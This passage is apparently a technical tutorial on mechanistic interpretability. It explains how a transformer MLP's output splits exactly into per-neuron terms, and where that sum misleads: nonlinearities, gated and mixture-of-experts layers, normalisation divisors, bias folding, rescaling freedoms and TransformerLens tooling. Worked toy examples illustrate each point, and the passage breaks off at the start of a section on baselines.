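# Splitting a transformer MLP's output into per-neuron contributions, and where the sum misleads

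## The parts of a transformer involved

Most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network that takes text and predicts which piece of text comes next. A transformer passes vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP contains thousands of simple units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, often want to know which neurons are responsible for a particular behaviour. They commonly start by writing an MLP's output as a sum with one term per neuron. The sum equals the output exactly, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. Nonlinear functions, constant offsets and cooperation between neurons all make it harder to infer from a neuron's term that the neuron caused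 the behaviour.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "The parents" might become two tokens, depending on the model. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

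From there on the model keeps one vector per token position and keeps adding to it. The attention block of the first layer reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result. The MLP of the first layer reads the updated vector and adds its own result, and so on up the stack. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one has to travel through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total out in full. With $h_0$ for the embedding, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ for the vectors that the two blocks of layer $k$ added, the residual stream after layer $L$ is

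$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

In a model with 32 layers, the final vector at each position is the sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

That doesn't make the 65 vectors independent of each other. Each block computes its output from the total so far, so if the attention block in layer 2 had added something different, the MLP in layer 5 would probably have added something different too. The equation lists what each block did add on one particular input. (What each block *would* have added under other circumstances is a separate matter, and a lot of the later trouble comes from mixing up the two.)

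Layers in this architecture can only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some MLP neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. These neurons may delete the information they respond to. A list of contributions can therefore contain two large entries that mostly cancel.

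### Attention moves information, the MLP works in place

An attention block runs several attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Elhage and colleagues treat attention's basic job as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

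*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that MLP layers act on each token independently, so they can't move information between positions. Each layer applies the same weights at every position and takes only the vector there as input.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the test fragment "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with a singular verb such as "does". The model predicts the verb from the vector at "like", the last position, but the noun that determines the verb's number is "athlete", four tokens earlier if each word is one token. The closer noun, "managers", is plural and would give the wrong answer. If an MLP neuron at "like" responds to the subject being singular, some attention head must already have moved that information there.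 The neuron may still be part of an explanation of the verb, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Inside one neuron

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation in a network, but uses it to mean one hidden unit in the middle of an MLP layer, as this report does. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer vector (typically four times longer), applies a simple function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector belongs to one neuron.

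Seen from a single neuron, the computation has these steps:

1. The neuron has its own **input weights** $w$, a vector as long as the residual stream, and usually an input bias $b$, a constant. From the MLP's input $x$ it computes one number, the **pre-activation** $z = w \cdot x + b$.
2. A fixed function $f$, the **nonlinearity**, turns this number into the **activation** $a = f(z)$.
3. The neuron also has a fixed vector $v$, its **value vector**, and it adds $a v$ to the residual stream.

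The only thing in step 3 that changes from input to input is the number $a$. The neuron always writes along the same line in space, sometimes more and sometimes less, and with some nonlinearities sometimes backwards. (Attention blocks also compute vectors that go by the name "values". They have nothing to do with these.)

Neurons are a better unit for this split than individual entries of the residual stream, because those entries are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate all the matrices that touch it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Each entry would then hold something different. Rotating the MLP's hidden units would change its output, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The neurons therefore form what is called a privileged basis, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something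 but doesn't guarantee it.

Three nonlinearities cover most of the models that come up in this literature. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\max(0, z)$. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below $z$. SiLU does something similar with the logistic function: $z / (1 + e^{-z})$. Some values:

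| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree for large positive inputs but differ below zero. When the pre-activation is negative, a ReLU neuron adds nothing to the MLP's output, while a GELU or SiLU neuron adds a small negative multiple of its value vector. GELU and SiLU also aren't monotonic, since the activation goes down when the pre-activation rises from −3 to −1.

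All three functions are also non-additive, which is why they are useful in a network. If one attention head contributes 2 to a neuron's pre-activation and another contributes −1, ReLU of their sum is 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The neuron's output therefore can't be split into separate contributions the way the residual stream can. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason they could not multiply through MLP layers as they had through attention.

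Many newer models use a gated MLP. Llama 3 uses a version called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two numbers from the same input. The neuron applies SiLU to the first number, the gate's pre-activation, and multiplies the result by the second, the output of the linear branch, to get its activation. If the gate's pre-activation is 2 and the linear branch gives −3, the activation is about 1.76 × −3, or −5.3. So a gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign, which an ordinary ReLU, GELU or SiLU neuron can't. The neuron's value vector works the same way as in an ungated MLP.

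### Normalisation

Each block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The rescaling keeps the vector's size in a reasonable range, however much the earlier layers have added to it.

The older method is LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction was dispensable and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries and multiplies by a gain $g_j$:

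$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j \, \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}.$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Llama 3 uses RMSNorm.

Under either method, the divisor depends on the input. For example, RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides the vector (1, 7) by its root mean square, 5, and returns (0.2, 1.4). If one component contributed 6 of the 7 in the second entry, removing it leaves (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm returns (1, 1). The first entry of the output is now five times as large, although the first entry of the input did not change.

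Elhage and colleagues argue that layer normalisation is a manageable problem for methods that add up contributions. The mean subtraction, gain and bias are the same operations on every input, so researchers can merge them into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the vector by a single number, which scales every contribution to it by the same factor. For a single input, the sum stays exact if researchers hold the divisor at its original value, but not if removing something changes the divisor. Elhage and colleagues also note that contributions that pass through different normalisation steps are hard to compare, since each step has its own divisor.

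### From the last vector to a prediction

After the final layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *VISIT* (2023) sets out this order of steps for models like GPT-2. The result is one score per token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

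$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}.$$

Probabilities are hard to split into contributions because each token's probability depends on every other token's logit through the softmax denominator. The logit difference, which is one candidate's logit minus another's (say "are" minus "is"), avoids this problem. Dividing the two probabilities cancels the denominator and leaves $p_{\text{are}} / p_{\text{is}} = e^{\ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}}$. A logit difference of 2 therefore means that "are" is about 7.4 times as likely as "is", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

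The logit difference between "are" and "is" ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A difference of 2 is consistent with a model that gives "are" 70% and "is" 9.5%, and also with one that gives them 0.7% and 0.095% and puts most of the probability on "who". The measure also doesn't distinguish between raising the logit for "are" and lowering the one for "is". These limits seem acceptable for a question about grammatical number, and Arora and colleagues use the logit difference as their metric on this kind of sentence.

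The other basic tool is ablation, which means replacing an activation with a baseline value, such as zero or its average over a dataset, and rerunning the model. If the logit difference changes, the activation affected it on that input.

### What a list of contributions is for

The method relies on the residual stream being a sum. The final vector is the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks added, so in principle we can separate each component's addition and ask how it affected the prediction. We can also split an MLP's addition by neuron, because its output is itself a sum over its neurons.

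Suppose a model continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and "The parent" with "is" rather than "are". A researcher would like the list to identify a small number of neurons that account for the difference, each with a role that a person can describe. For example, one neuron might have a high activation after a plural subject and a value vector that raises "are" relative to "is". The researcher could then ask whether the model relies on a handful of neurons or on thousands, whether the same neurons also affect the choice between "like" and "likes", and whether the model would start making agreement errors without them. Barez and colleagues illustrate a clean case with an imaginary neuron for the word "blue". Its activation is large when the word is present and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation makes the model's output more or less blue-related. They add that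 individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a human would consider unrelated, so the neuron that raises "are" after "parents" may well have a second role unrelated to plurals.

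## Writing an MLP's output as a sum over neurons

Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, and the entries of the vector are the weights. An MLP ends with a multiplication of this kind. The vector holds the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the layer's $n$ neurons, and column $i$ of the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ is the value vector $v_i$ of neuron $i$. So

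$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, a + b_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_i = f(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $x$ is the normalised vector that the MLP reads and $b_{\text{out}}$ is the output bias. That is the whole derivation. It needs no approximation and no assumption about $f$, because the nonlinearity has already done its work by the time the activations reach the output matrix. (Code often stores the matrix the other way round, and then the value vectors are its rows.)

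*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) gave the sum the interpretation that much later work builds on. It calls a neuron's input weights a key and its value vector a value. The dot product of the key with the input, after ReLU, gives a "memory coefficient", which sets how much of the value the layer adds. The paper compares this with neural memories, an older kind of layer that looks up stored vectors in almost the same way but passes the coefficients through a softmax, so that they sum to 1. An MLP's coefficients don't have to sum to 1, so one neuron's activation can rise without any other's falling, and hundreds can be large at once. The algebra doesn't show whether the keys match patterns that a person would recognise, which has to be tested by experiment.

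Terminology and the treatment of biases vary. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) call the input weights the "subkey", the value vector the "subvalue" and the activation the "coefficient score". Geva and colleagues leave biases out of their first equation but restore the output bias when they discuss how the values combine.

Substituting this sum into the equation for the residual stream splits every MLP output into neuron terms. Llama-7B, one of the two models that Yu and Ananiadou study, has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, so the final vector at each position is the sum of 352,256 neuron terms, the embedding and the attention outputs.

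### A network with three neurons

The toy MLP below has three ReLU neurons, and its input and output are vectors with two entries each. The input is (2, 1) and the output bias is (0.5, −0.5).

| Neuron | Input weights | Input bias | Pre-activation | Activation | Value vector | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
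| 3 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |

For neuron 2, the pre-activation is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 2. ReLU leaves it at 2, and 2 × (−1, 1) gives the term (−2, 2). The three terms add up to (1, 2). Adding the output bias gives the layer's output, (1.5, 1.5).

Now suppose there are two candidate next tokens, A and B, and that the first entry of the output is what the layer adds to A's logit and the second is what it adds to B's. (This ignores the final normalisation.) Each term's effect on the logit difference, A minus B, is its first entry minus its second:

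- neuron 1 adds 3
- neuron 2 adds −4
- neuron 3 adds 0
- the output bias adds 1

The total is 0, so the layer as a whole is neutral between the two tokens, although the neurons alone favour B by 1. Someone who listed only the neurons would wrongly conclude that this MLP pushes the model towards B, even though every number in the list is correct.

Neuron 3 has the longest of the three value vectors but adds nothing on this input. If the second entry of the input were 3 instead of 1, neuron 3's pre-activation would be 1 and it would add (0, 5), more than either of the other neurons adds on the original input. Which neurons matter therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

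### Gated MLPs

In a gated MLP the output matrix does the same job as before, and only the formula for the activation changes. For SwiGLU without biases it is

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{lin}}_i \cdot x).$$

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) writes the SwiGLU layer in this form and identifies each term as one neuron's contribution to the residual stream. GeGLU, the variant in Gemma models, uses GELU instead of SiLU, but the sum is otherwise the same.

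Transformer MLPs often have no output bias, so the neuron terms alone make up the output. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, trace this to Noam Shazeer, who defined the general variants of gated MLPs with biases in both branches but omitted them from the versions he tested in transformers. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma checkpoints that Shi and Fu examine have no output bias.

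The common mistake with gated MLPs is to record only the SiLU output instead of the neuron's full activation. The gated neuron from earlier has an activation of about 1.76 × −3, or −5.3. If its value vector is (−1, 1), its term is (5.3, −5.3), which favours A. Using only the SiLU output, 1.76, gives (−1.76, 1.76), which seems to favour B.

It is safest to record the vector that enters the last matrix multiplication, whatever the software calls it. In TransformerLens, a widely used library, that vector is named `hook_post`, according to the documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*. The similarly named `hook_pre` is the gate's pre-activation, and `hook_pre_linear` is the linear branch. All three are available only in the module's compatibility mode. Outside that mode, the library exposes only the MLP's input and output.

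### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. A small network, the router, chooses the experts and gives each a weight. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes the weights as positive for the selected experts and zero for the others, and the experts as typically SwiGLU networks. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

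*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) rewrites that as a sum over neurons. With $\alpha_e$ for the router's weight on expert $e$,

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_e \alpha_e \sum_i a_{e,i}\, v_{e,i} = \sum_{e,i} (\alpha_e\, a_{e,i})\, v_{e,i}.$$

The router weight is one number per expert, so it can be grouped with either the activation or the value vector. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* scales the value vector by it and keeps the plain $a_{e,i}$ as the neuron's activation. Multiplying it into the activation instead keeps the value vector the same on every input, and the weighted activation is then the number that multiplies that vector. Each neuron's term in the sum is the same either way, but a ranking of neurons by activation can change. If one expert has weight 0.7 and contains a neuron at 2, and another has weight 0.3 and contains a neuron at 4, the second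 neuron ranks higher without the router weight (4 against 2) but lower with it (1.2 against 1.4).

So for each position a researcher needs the identity of the selected experts, their router weights and the vector that enters each one's output matrix. Neurons in unselected experts have terms of exactly zero, and normally the model never computes their activations. Some architectures also have shared experts that process every token. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives these a weight of 1 when they are always active. (Its formula for a neuron's contribution, as printed, multiplies the router weight by the gate projection alone, without SiLU or the linear branch. Numbers computed that way would not add up to the layer's output.)

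If the experts have output biases, each bias is multiplied by its expert's router weight, so the total bias varies with the input. If the code applies the router weight to an expert's input rather than its output, the recorded activation already reflects the weight, and multiplying by it again would count it twice.

### Models that normalise after the MLP

Gemma 2 normalises twice, once before the MLP and once after it. The second step is an RMSNorm on the MLP's output, and only the rescaled vector goes into the residual stream. Let $m$ be the MLP's output, $r$ its root mean square and $g$ the vector of gains. Then the layer adds

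$$\text{RMSNorm}(m) = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{r}\,(g \odot v_i) + \frac{1}{r}\,(g \odot b_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gains are the same on every input, so they can go into the value vectors once and for all. The divisor $r$ has to come from the forward pass, along with the activations.

As with the normalisation before each block, the sum is exact only while the divisor keeps its recorded value. Here, though, the divisor depends on all the neurons in the layer, so each neuron's term depends on the others. For example, an RMSNorm with gains of 1 after the toy network would divide the output (1.5, 1.5) by its root mean square, 1.5, giving (1, 1) and shrinking neuron 1's term from (3, 0) to (2, 0). Without neuron 2, the MLP's output would be (3.5, −0.5), whose root mean square is 2.5. Neuron 1's term would then be (1.2, 0), although its activation and value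 vector are unchanged. Subtracting neuron 2's normalised term from (1, 1) predicts a normalised output of (2.33, −0.33) without neuron 2, but the true result is (1.4, −0.2).

General-purpose tools may not handle this step. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the function `get_neuron_results` only multiplies the recorded activations by the output matrix. For a model like Gemma 2, it returns each neuron's share of $m$, which is not what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

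### Checking that the terms add up

Each of these variants offers a chance to record the wrong quantity or drop a factor, and the resulting numbers usually look plausible. Fortunately the identity is exact, so it's easy to test:

1. Run the model on some ordinary text and record, at one layer and position, the vector that enters the output matrix and, separately, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.
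2. Multiply each activation by its value vector, include any router weights, divisor or gains, add up the results and add the output bias if there is one.
3. Subtract the total from the recorded output, and compare the length of the difference with the length of the output.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference should be a tiny fraction of the output. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, where rounding alone may cause a mismatch of about a percent. Repeating the check in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding is the cause.

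The pattern of a larger mismatch often indicates its cause. If the difference is the same vector on every input, the output bias is probably missing. In the toy network, leaving it out gives a difference of (0.5, −0.5) every time. If the total points in the right direction but its length is off by a factor that varies from input to input, the sum is probably missing a normalisation divisor, or a router weight in a layer that selects one expert at a time. If each entry of the vector is off by its own fixed factor, the gains are missing. A total that looks nothing like the output suggests that the recorded numbers are one branch of a gated MLP, or come from another layer.

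A researcher has to compare the sum of the neuron terms with an output recorded separately. Another TransformerLens function stacks the neuron terms of all the layers up to a chosen point and can append a remainder. It computes the remainder by subtracting the sum of the neuron terms from the residual stream, so the stack and remainder add up to the residual stream even when the terms are wrong. The remainder should equal the embedding plus the attention outputs plus the MLPs' output biases, so a researcher can check the terms by recording those separately and comparing their sum with the remainder.

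Storing every term as a full vector takes about 45 million numbers per layer and position in Llama-7B (11,008 neurons times 4,096 entries). Someone who only cares about one direction, such as A minus B, can instead take the dot product of each value vector with that direction and then multiply by the neuron's activation, which leaves one number per neuron. The check still works. In the toy network, the neurons contribute 3, −4 and 0 and the bias contributes 1, and their sum should match the output's value in that direction, which is 0.

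### Other sums that give the same vector

Passing this check shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that neurons are the right pieces to split the output into, since infinitely many other sums would also pass.

The output vector alone doesn't determine how much each neuron contributed. The toy network has three value vectors in a two-dimensional space, so different activations can produce the same output. The actual activations of 1, 2 and 0 produced (1, 2), but activations of 1/3, 0 and 0.4 would have produced (1, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 2), which is also (1, 2). Neuron 2 is the main reason that the neurons' combined output favours B in the actual computation, whereas in the alternative it has zero activation and neuron 3 is responsible.

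This ambiguity is much greater in real layers. The model that Geva and colleagues study has 4,096 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 entries, so there are at least 3,072 independent ways to change a layer's activations without changing its output. A researcher therefore can't work back from an MLP's output alone to the neurons that produced it, but recording the activations shows which combination the model used.

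A second kind of freedom remains even with the activations in hand, because one can regroup them. Replace neurons 1 and 2 of the toy network with two new units, one holding the sum of their activations (3) and the other holding the first minus the second (−1). Give the sum the vector (1, 0.5) and the difference the vector (2, −0.5). The new terms are (3, 1.5) and (−2, 0.5), and they add up to (1, 2), on this input and on every other. Their effects on A minus B are 1.5 and −2.5, where the original neurons had 3 and −4. As arithmetic, neither account is better than the other. In general, for any invertible matrix $R$,

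$$W_{\text{out}}\, a = (W_{\text{out}} R)(R^{-1} a),$$

and each choice of $R$ gives another exact sum.

The reason to prefer the neurons is that they are the privileged basis, the units that the nonlinearity acts on one at a time. Neuron 1's activation takes one weighted sum of the inputs and one application of ReLU, but computing the "sum" unit requires computing neurons 1 and 2 and then adding them. If $f$ were linear, this asymmetry would vanish, and there would be no reason to prefer the neurons to the sum and difference. The output alone doesn't show the asymmetry, because it lies in how the layer computes that output.

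Arora and colleagues have some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. On their subject-verb agreement sentences, they looked for a small set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that could preserve the logit difference when they replaced the others with their averages. They compared neurons, using the activations that enter the output matrix, with the individual entries of the MLP's output, which the model's nonlinearities don't single out. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the output entries as the "neuron" baseline, which probably made neurons look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the gap is so large because neurons form a privileged basis, but the comparison doesn't isolate this from other differences between the two sets of components.

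That result favours neurons over output entries, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best possible pieces. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of learned directions, with only a few active at a time. In the same experiments, they did better than neurons at first, and the gap closed only when Arora and colleagues switched to a better method of choosing components. But an autoencoder only approximates the original vector and leaves an error term, whereas the neuron contributions plus the bias equal the MLP's output exactly.

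### Moving scale and sign around

Even once the neurons are chosen, their activations and value vectors are partly a matter of convention. Because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$, multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and input bias by $c$ and dividing its value vector by $c$ does not change the network's output. For example, rescaling neuron 1 of the toy network with $c = 4$ gives it input weights (4, 0), input bias −4 and value vector (0.75, 0). On the input (2, 1), its activation is then 4 instead of 1, which is twice neuron 2's activation instead of half, but its term is still (3, 0).

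So it makes little sense to call one ReLU neuron more active than another because its activation is larger, or more powerful because its value vector is longer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may limit this freedom somewhat during training by discouraging very uneven splits of scale between the activation and the value vector. The neuron's term in the sum doesn't depend on the split, and neither does the ratio of its activations on two inputs.

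This exchange doesn't work exactly for GELU or SiLU. For example, SiLU of 2 is 1.76, and SiLU of 4 is 3.93, which is more than twice as large. The rule holds approximately for large positive pre-activations, where both functions are close to ReLU, and fails around zero.

The linear branch of a gated MLP can be rescaled even more freely than a ReLU neuron. Since nothing nonlinear acts on that branch alone, one can multiply its weights by any nonzero $c$, including a negative one, and divide the value vector by the same $c$ without changing the output. When Shi and Fu try to reconstruct the weights of such a layer from its inputs and outputs, they can determine the product of a neuron's linear-branch weights and its value vector, but not how to divide the scale between the two. The gate's weights can't be rescaled this way, because their output passes through SiLU or GELU.

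With $c = -1$, the exchange flips the sign of both vectors. The gated neuron above, with an activation of −5.3 and the value vector (−1, 1), is the same neuron as one with an activation of 5.3 and the value vector (1, −1). Calling a gated neuron a "B neuron" because its value vector points towards B is therefore meaningless without also giving the sign of its activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, account for this when they classify neurons by how their weight vectors line up. They ignore the sign of the similarity between a neuron's gate weights and its value vector, because this exchange reverses it, but keep the sign of the similarity between the linear-branch weights and the value vector, which the exchange leaves unchanged.

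## Handling bias terms and choosing a baseline

The toy network's output bias of (0.5, −0.5) is the same on every input and isn't part of any neuron's contribution. Real models have similar constants in several places, and some neurons' activations vary so little that their contributions are effectively constant too.

### Which models have which constants

GPT-2 and Llama 3 are near the two extremes:

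| Constant | Where it enters | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input bias | each neuron's pre-activation | yes | no |
| Output bias | after the sum over neurons | yes | no |
| Attention biases | inside and after the attention heads | yes | no |
| LayerNorm shift | the end of each normalisation step | yes | no |
| Unembedding bias | the logits | only after folding | no |

The LayerNorm shift is the learned bias that LayerNorm adds after applying the gain; RMSNorm has no shift. Some models have biases in only some of their components. Qwen2.5, for example, has them on the queries, keys and values in attention but not in its MLPs.

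### The output bias gets its own line

The output bias is added after the sum over neurons, so any way of dividing it among them is arbitrary. Dividing it equally in the toy network would give the three neurons contributions of 3.33, −3.67 and 0.33 to A minus B, even though neuron 3 contributed nothing on that input. Dividing it in proportion to the activations would give different numbers with the same total. The usual solution is to list the bias separately.

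TransformerLens's full decomposition of the residual stream has one row per attention head, one per neuron, rows for the token and position embeddings, and a last row, labelled "bias", that sums the biases of all layers. If a researcher keeps each MLP whole instead of splitting it into neurons, TransformerLens leaves the MLP biases out of that row because the MLP outputs already contain them.

A fixed vector in the residual stream affects the logits by different amounts on different inputs, because the final normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on the input. If the divisor is 2 on one input and 4 on another, the toy network's output bias adds 0.5 to A minus B in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

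### The input bias is a threshold

The input bias can't be a separate term in this sum because it is added before the nonlinearity. In a ReLU neuron, it sets a threshold. Neuron 1 has input weights (1, 0) and an input bias of −1, so it is active only when the first entry of the input exceeds 1.

The effect of a neuron's input bias depends on the input. Removing neuron 3's bias of −2 would raise its activation from 0 to 1 on the input (2, 1), adding (0, 5) to the output, but would change nothing on (2, 0), where the pre-activation would only rise from −2 to 0. The recorded activation already includes this effect, so the sum needs no separate term for it. The input bias needs separate treatment only when a researcher explains the pre-activation itself, and some methods then split the bias among the earlier components.

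### Folding the LayerNorm shift into the weights

The biases in a GPT-2 checkpoint are not quite the thresholds that the neurons apply, because the LayerNorm shift also affects the pre-activation. Let $\hat{x}$ be the vector after LayerNorm's centring and division, $g$ the gains and $\beta$ the shift. A neuron with input weights $w$ and input bias $b$ computes

$$w \cdot (g \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (w \odot g) \cdot \hat{x} + (b + w \cdot \beta).$$

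The right-hand side describes a neuron that reads $\hat{x}$ directly, with input weights $w \odot g$ and input bias $b + w \cdot \beta$. Rewriting the network this way, called folding, leaves every output unchanged. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call $b + w \cdot \beta$ the neuron's effective bias. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this equivalence to set all the gains in GPT-2 Small to 1 and all the shifts to 0, and notes that TransformerLens folds automatically when it loads a pretrained model.

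Suppose that a LayerNorm with gains of 1.5 and a shift of (0.5, 2.5) comes before the toy network. When a vector has only two entries and they differ, centring and division can produce only (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The MLP therefore receives just two inputs: (2, 1), which is the one used so far, and (−1, 4). Folding gives:

| Neuron | Original input bias | Folded input weights | Folded input bias | Activation on (2, 1) | Activation on (−1, 4) |
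|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 2 changes the most. Its original bias of −1, the value stored in the checkpoint, looks like a threshold that the input has to overcome, but its folded bias is +2, so it is active by default. Its two folded weights are equal, and LayerNorm's centring makes the entries of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero, so the input has no effect on this neuron.

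The centring is linear, so one can apply it to each neuron's term separately. TransformerLens does this for LayerNorm models and skips it for RMSNorm models. Centring changes neuron 3's value vector from (0, 5) to (−2.5, 2.5) and leaves its effect on A minus B at −5.

The shift of the final LayerNorm folds into the unembedding in the same way. This gives GPT-2 an unembedding bias, one number per vocabulary token, which favours some tokens over others regardless of the text. According to the TransformerLens documentation, projecting to the vocabulary with or without this bias is acceptable, but it advises folding first if the bias is left out. Otherwise the normalisation step still adds the shift to the result.

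The TransformerLens function `logit_attrs` scores each component by multiplying it by the unembedding directions, and doesn't add the unembedding bias. A researcher who sums the scores of all the components in a folded GPT-2 will therefore get the logit difference minus the difference between the two tokens' unembedding biases. The function applies the final centring and division but not the gains, so its scores are correct only if the gains are already in the unembedding matrix. Folding an RMSNorm moves only gains, so a Llama model still has no bias afterwards.

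### Neurons that work as biases

Neuron 2 adds (−2, 2) on both inputs the toy network can receive. Deleting the neuron and adding (−2, 2) to the output bias would leave the network's outputs unchanged. A model without bias parameters can produce constants this way, using neurons that are active on nearly every input.

Few real neurons are perfectly constant, but one can split any neuron's activation into its mean $\bar{a}_i$ over a dataset and its deviation from that mean:

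$$\text{MLP}(x) = \Big(b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \bar{a}_i v_i\Big) + \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\, v_i.$$

The first bracket is the layer's mean output. It is the same on every input, so it acts as a bias even when $b_{\text{out}}$ is zero.

Arora and colleagues found such neurons when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Twelve neurons appeared in their results for every dataset, at many token positions. Arora and colleagues excluded them by hand, reasoning that these neurons are always activated and don't seem to provide task-specific information. Three of the twelve (neuron 4786 in layer 2, neuron 7012 in layer 5 and neuron 4208 in layer 13) are also among the "always on" neurons that Shilov, Fel and colleagues set aside in the base version of the same model in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals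 Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). This overlap makes it less likely that these neurons appeared only because of one set of prompts.

Still, the activation of a neuron that is active on every input can vary. If it ranges from 5 to 15 with a mean of 10, the mean works as a bias, but the deviations from it may carry information about the text. Excluding the neuron discards both, whereas the equation above keeps the deviations.

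Some of these constants are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream were thousands of times larger than the typical entry. (The "activations" in the title are these entries, not the activations of MLP neurons.) They appeared mostly at the first token and had nearly the same values whatever the text. In Llama 2 7B, setting them to zero severely damaged the model's performance, but setting them to their averages over many texts made almost no difference, as would be true of a bias. Sun and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit bias parameters in its attention heads, and the massive activations did not develop.

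In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later traced very large constant entries of this kind to single numbers in the output matrices of early MLPs, each of which is one entry of one neuron's value vector. Removing one of these numbers could raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about three orders of magnitude. So a neuron can be indispensable to a model even when its output gives later layers almost no information about the text.

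A mean over all positions can mislead when a neuron's activation is concentrated at the first token. If a neuron has an activation of 1,000 at the first token of a 100-token text and 0 everywhere else, its mean is 10, a value it never takes. Computing a separate mean for each position avoids this problem, as does leaving the first token out of the mean.

### The same neurons under three baselines

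Subtracting the mean is one case of a more general choice. For any set of baseline activations $a_i^0$,

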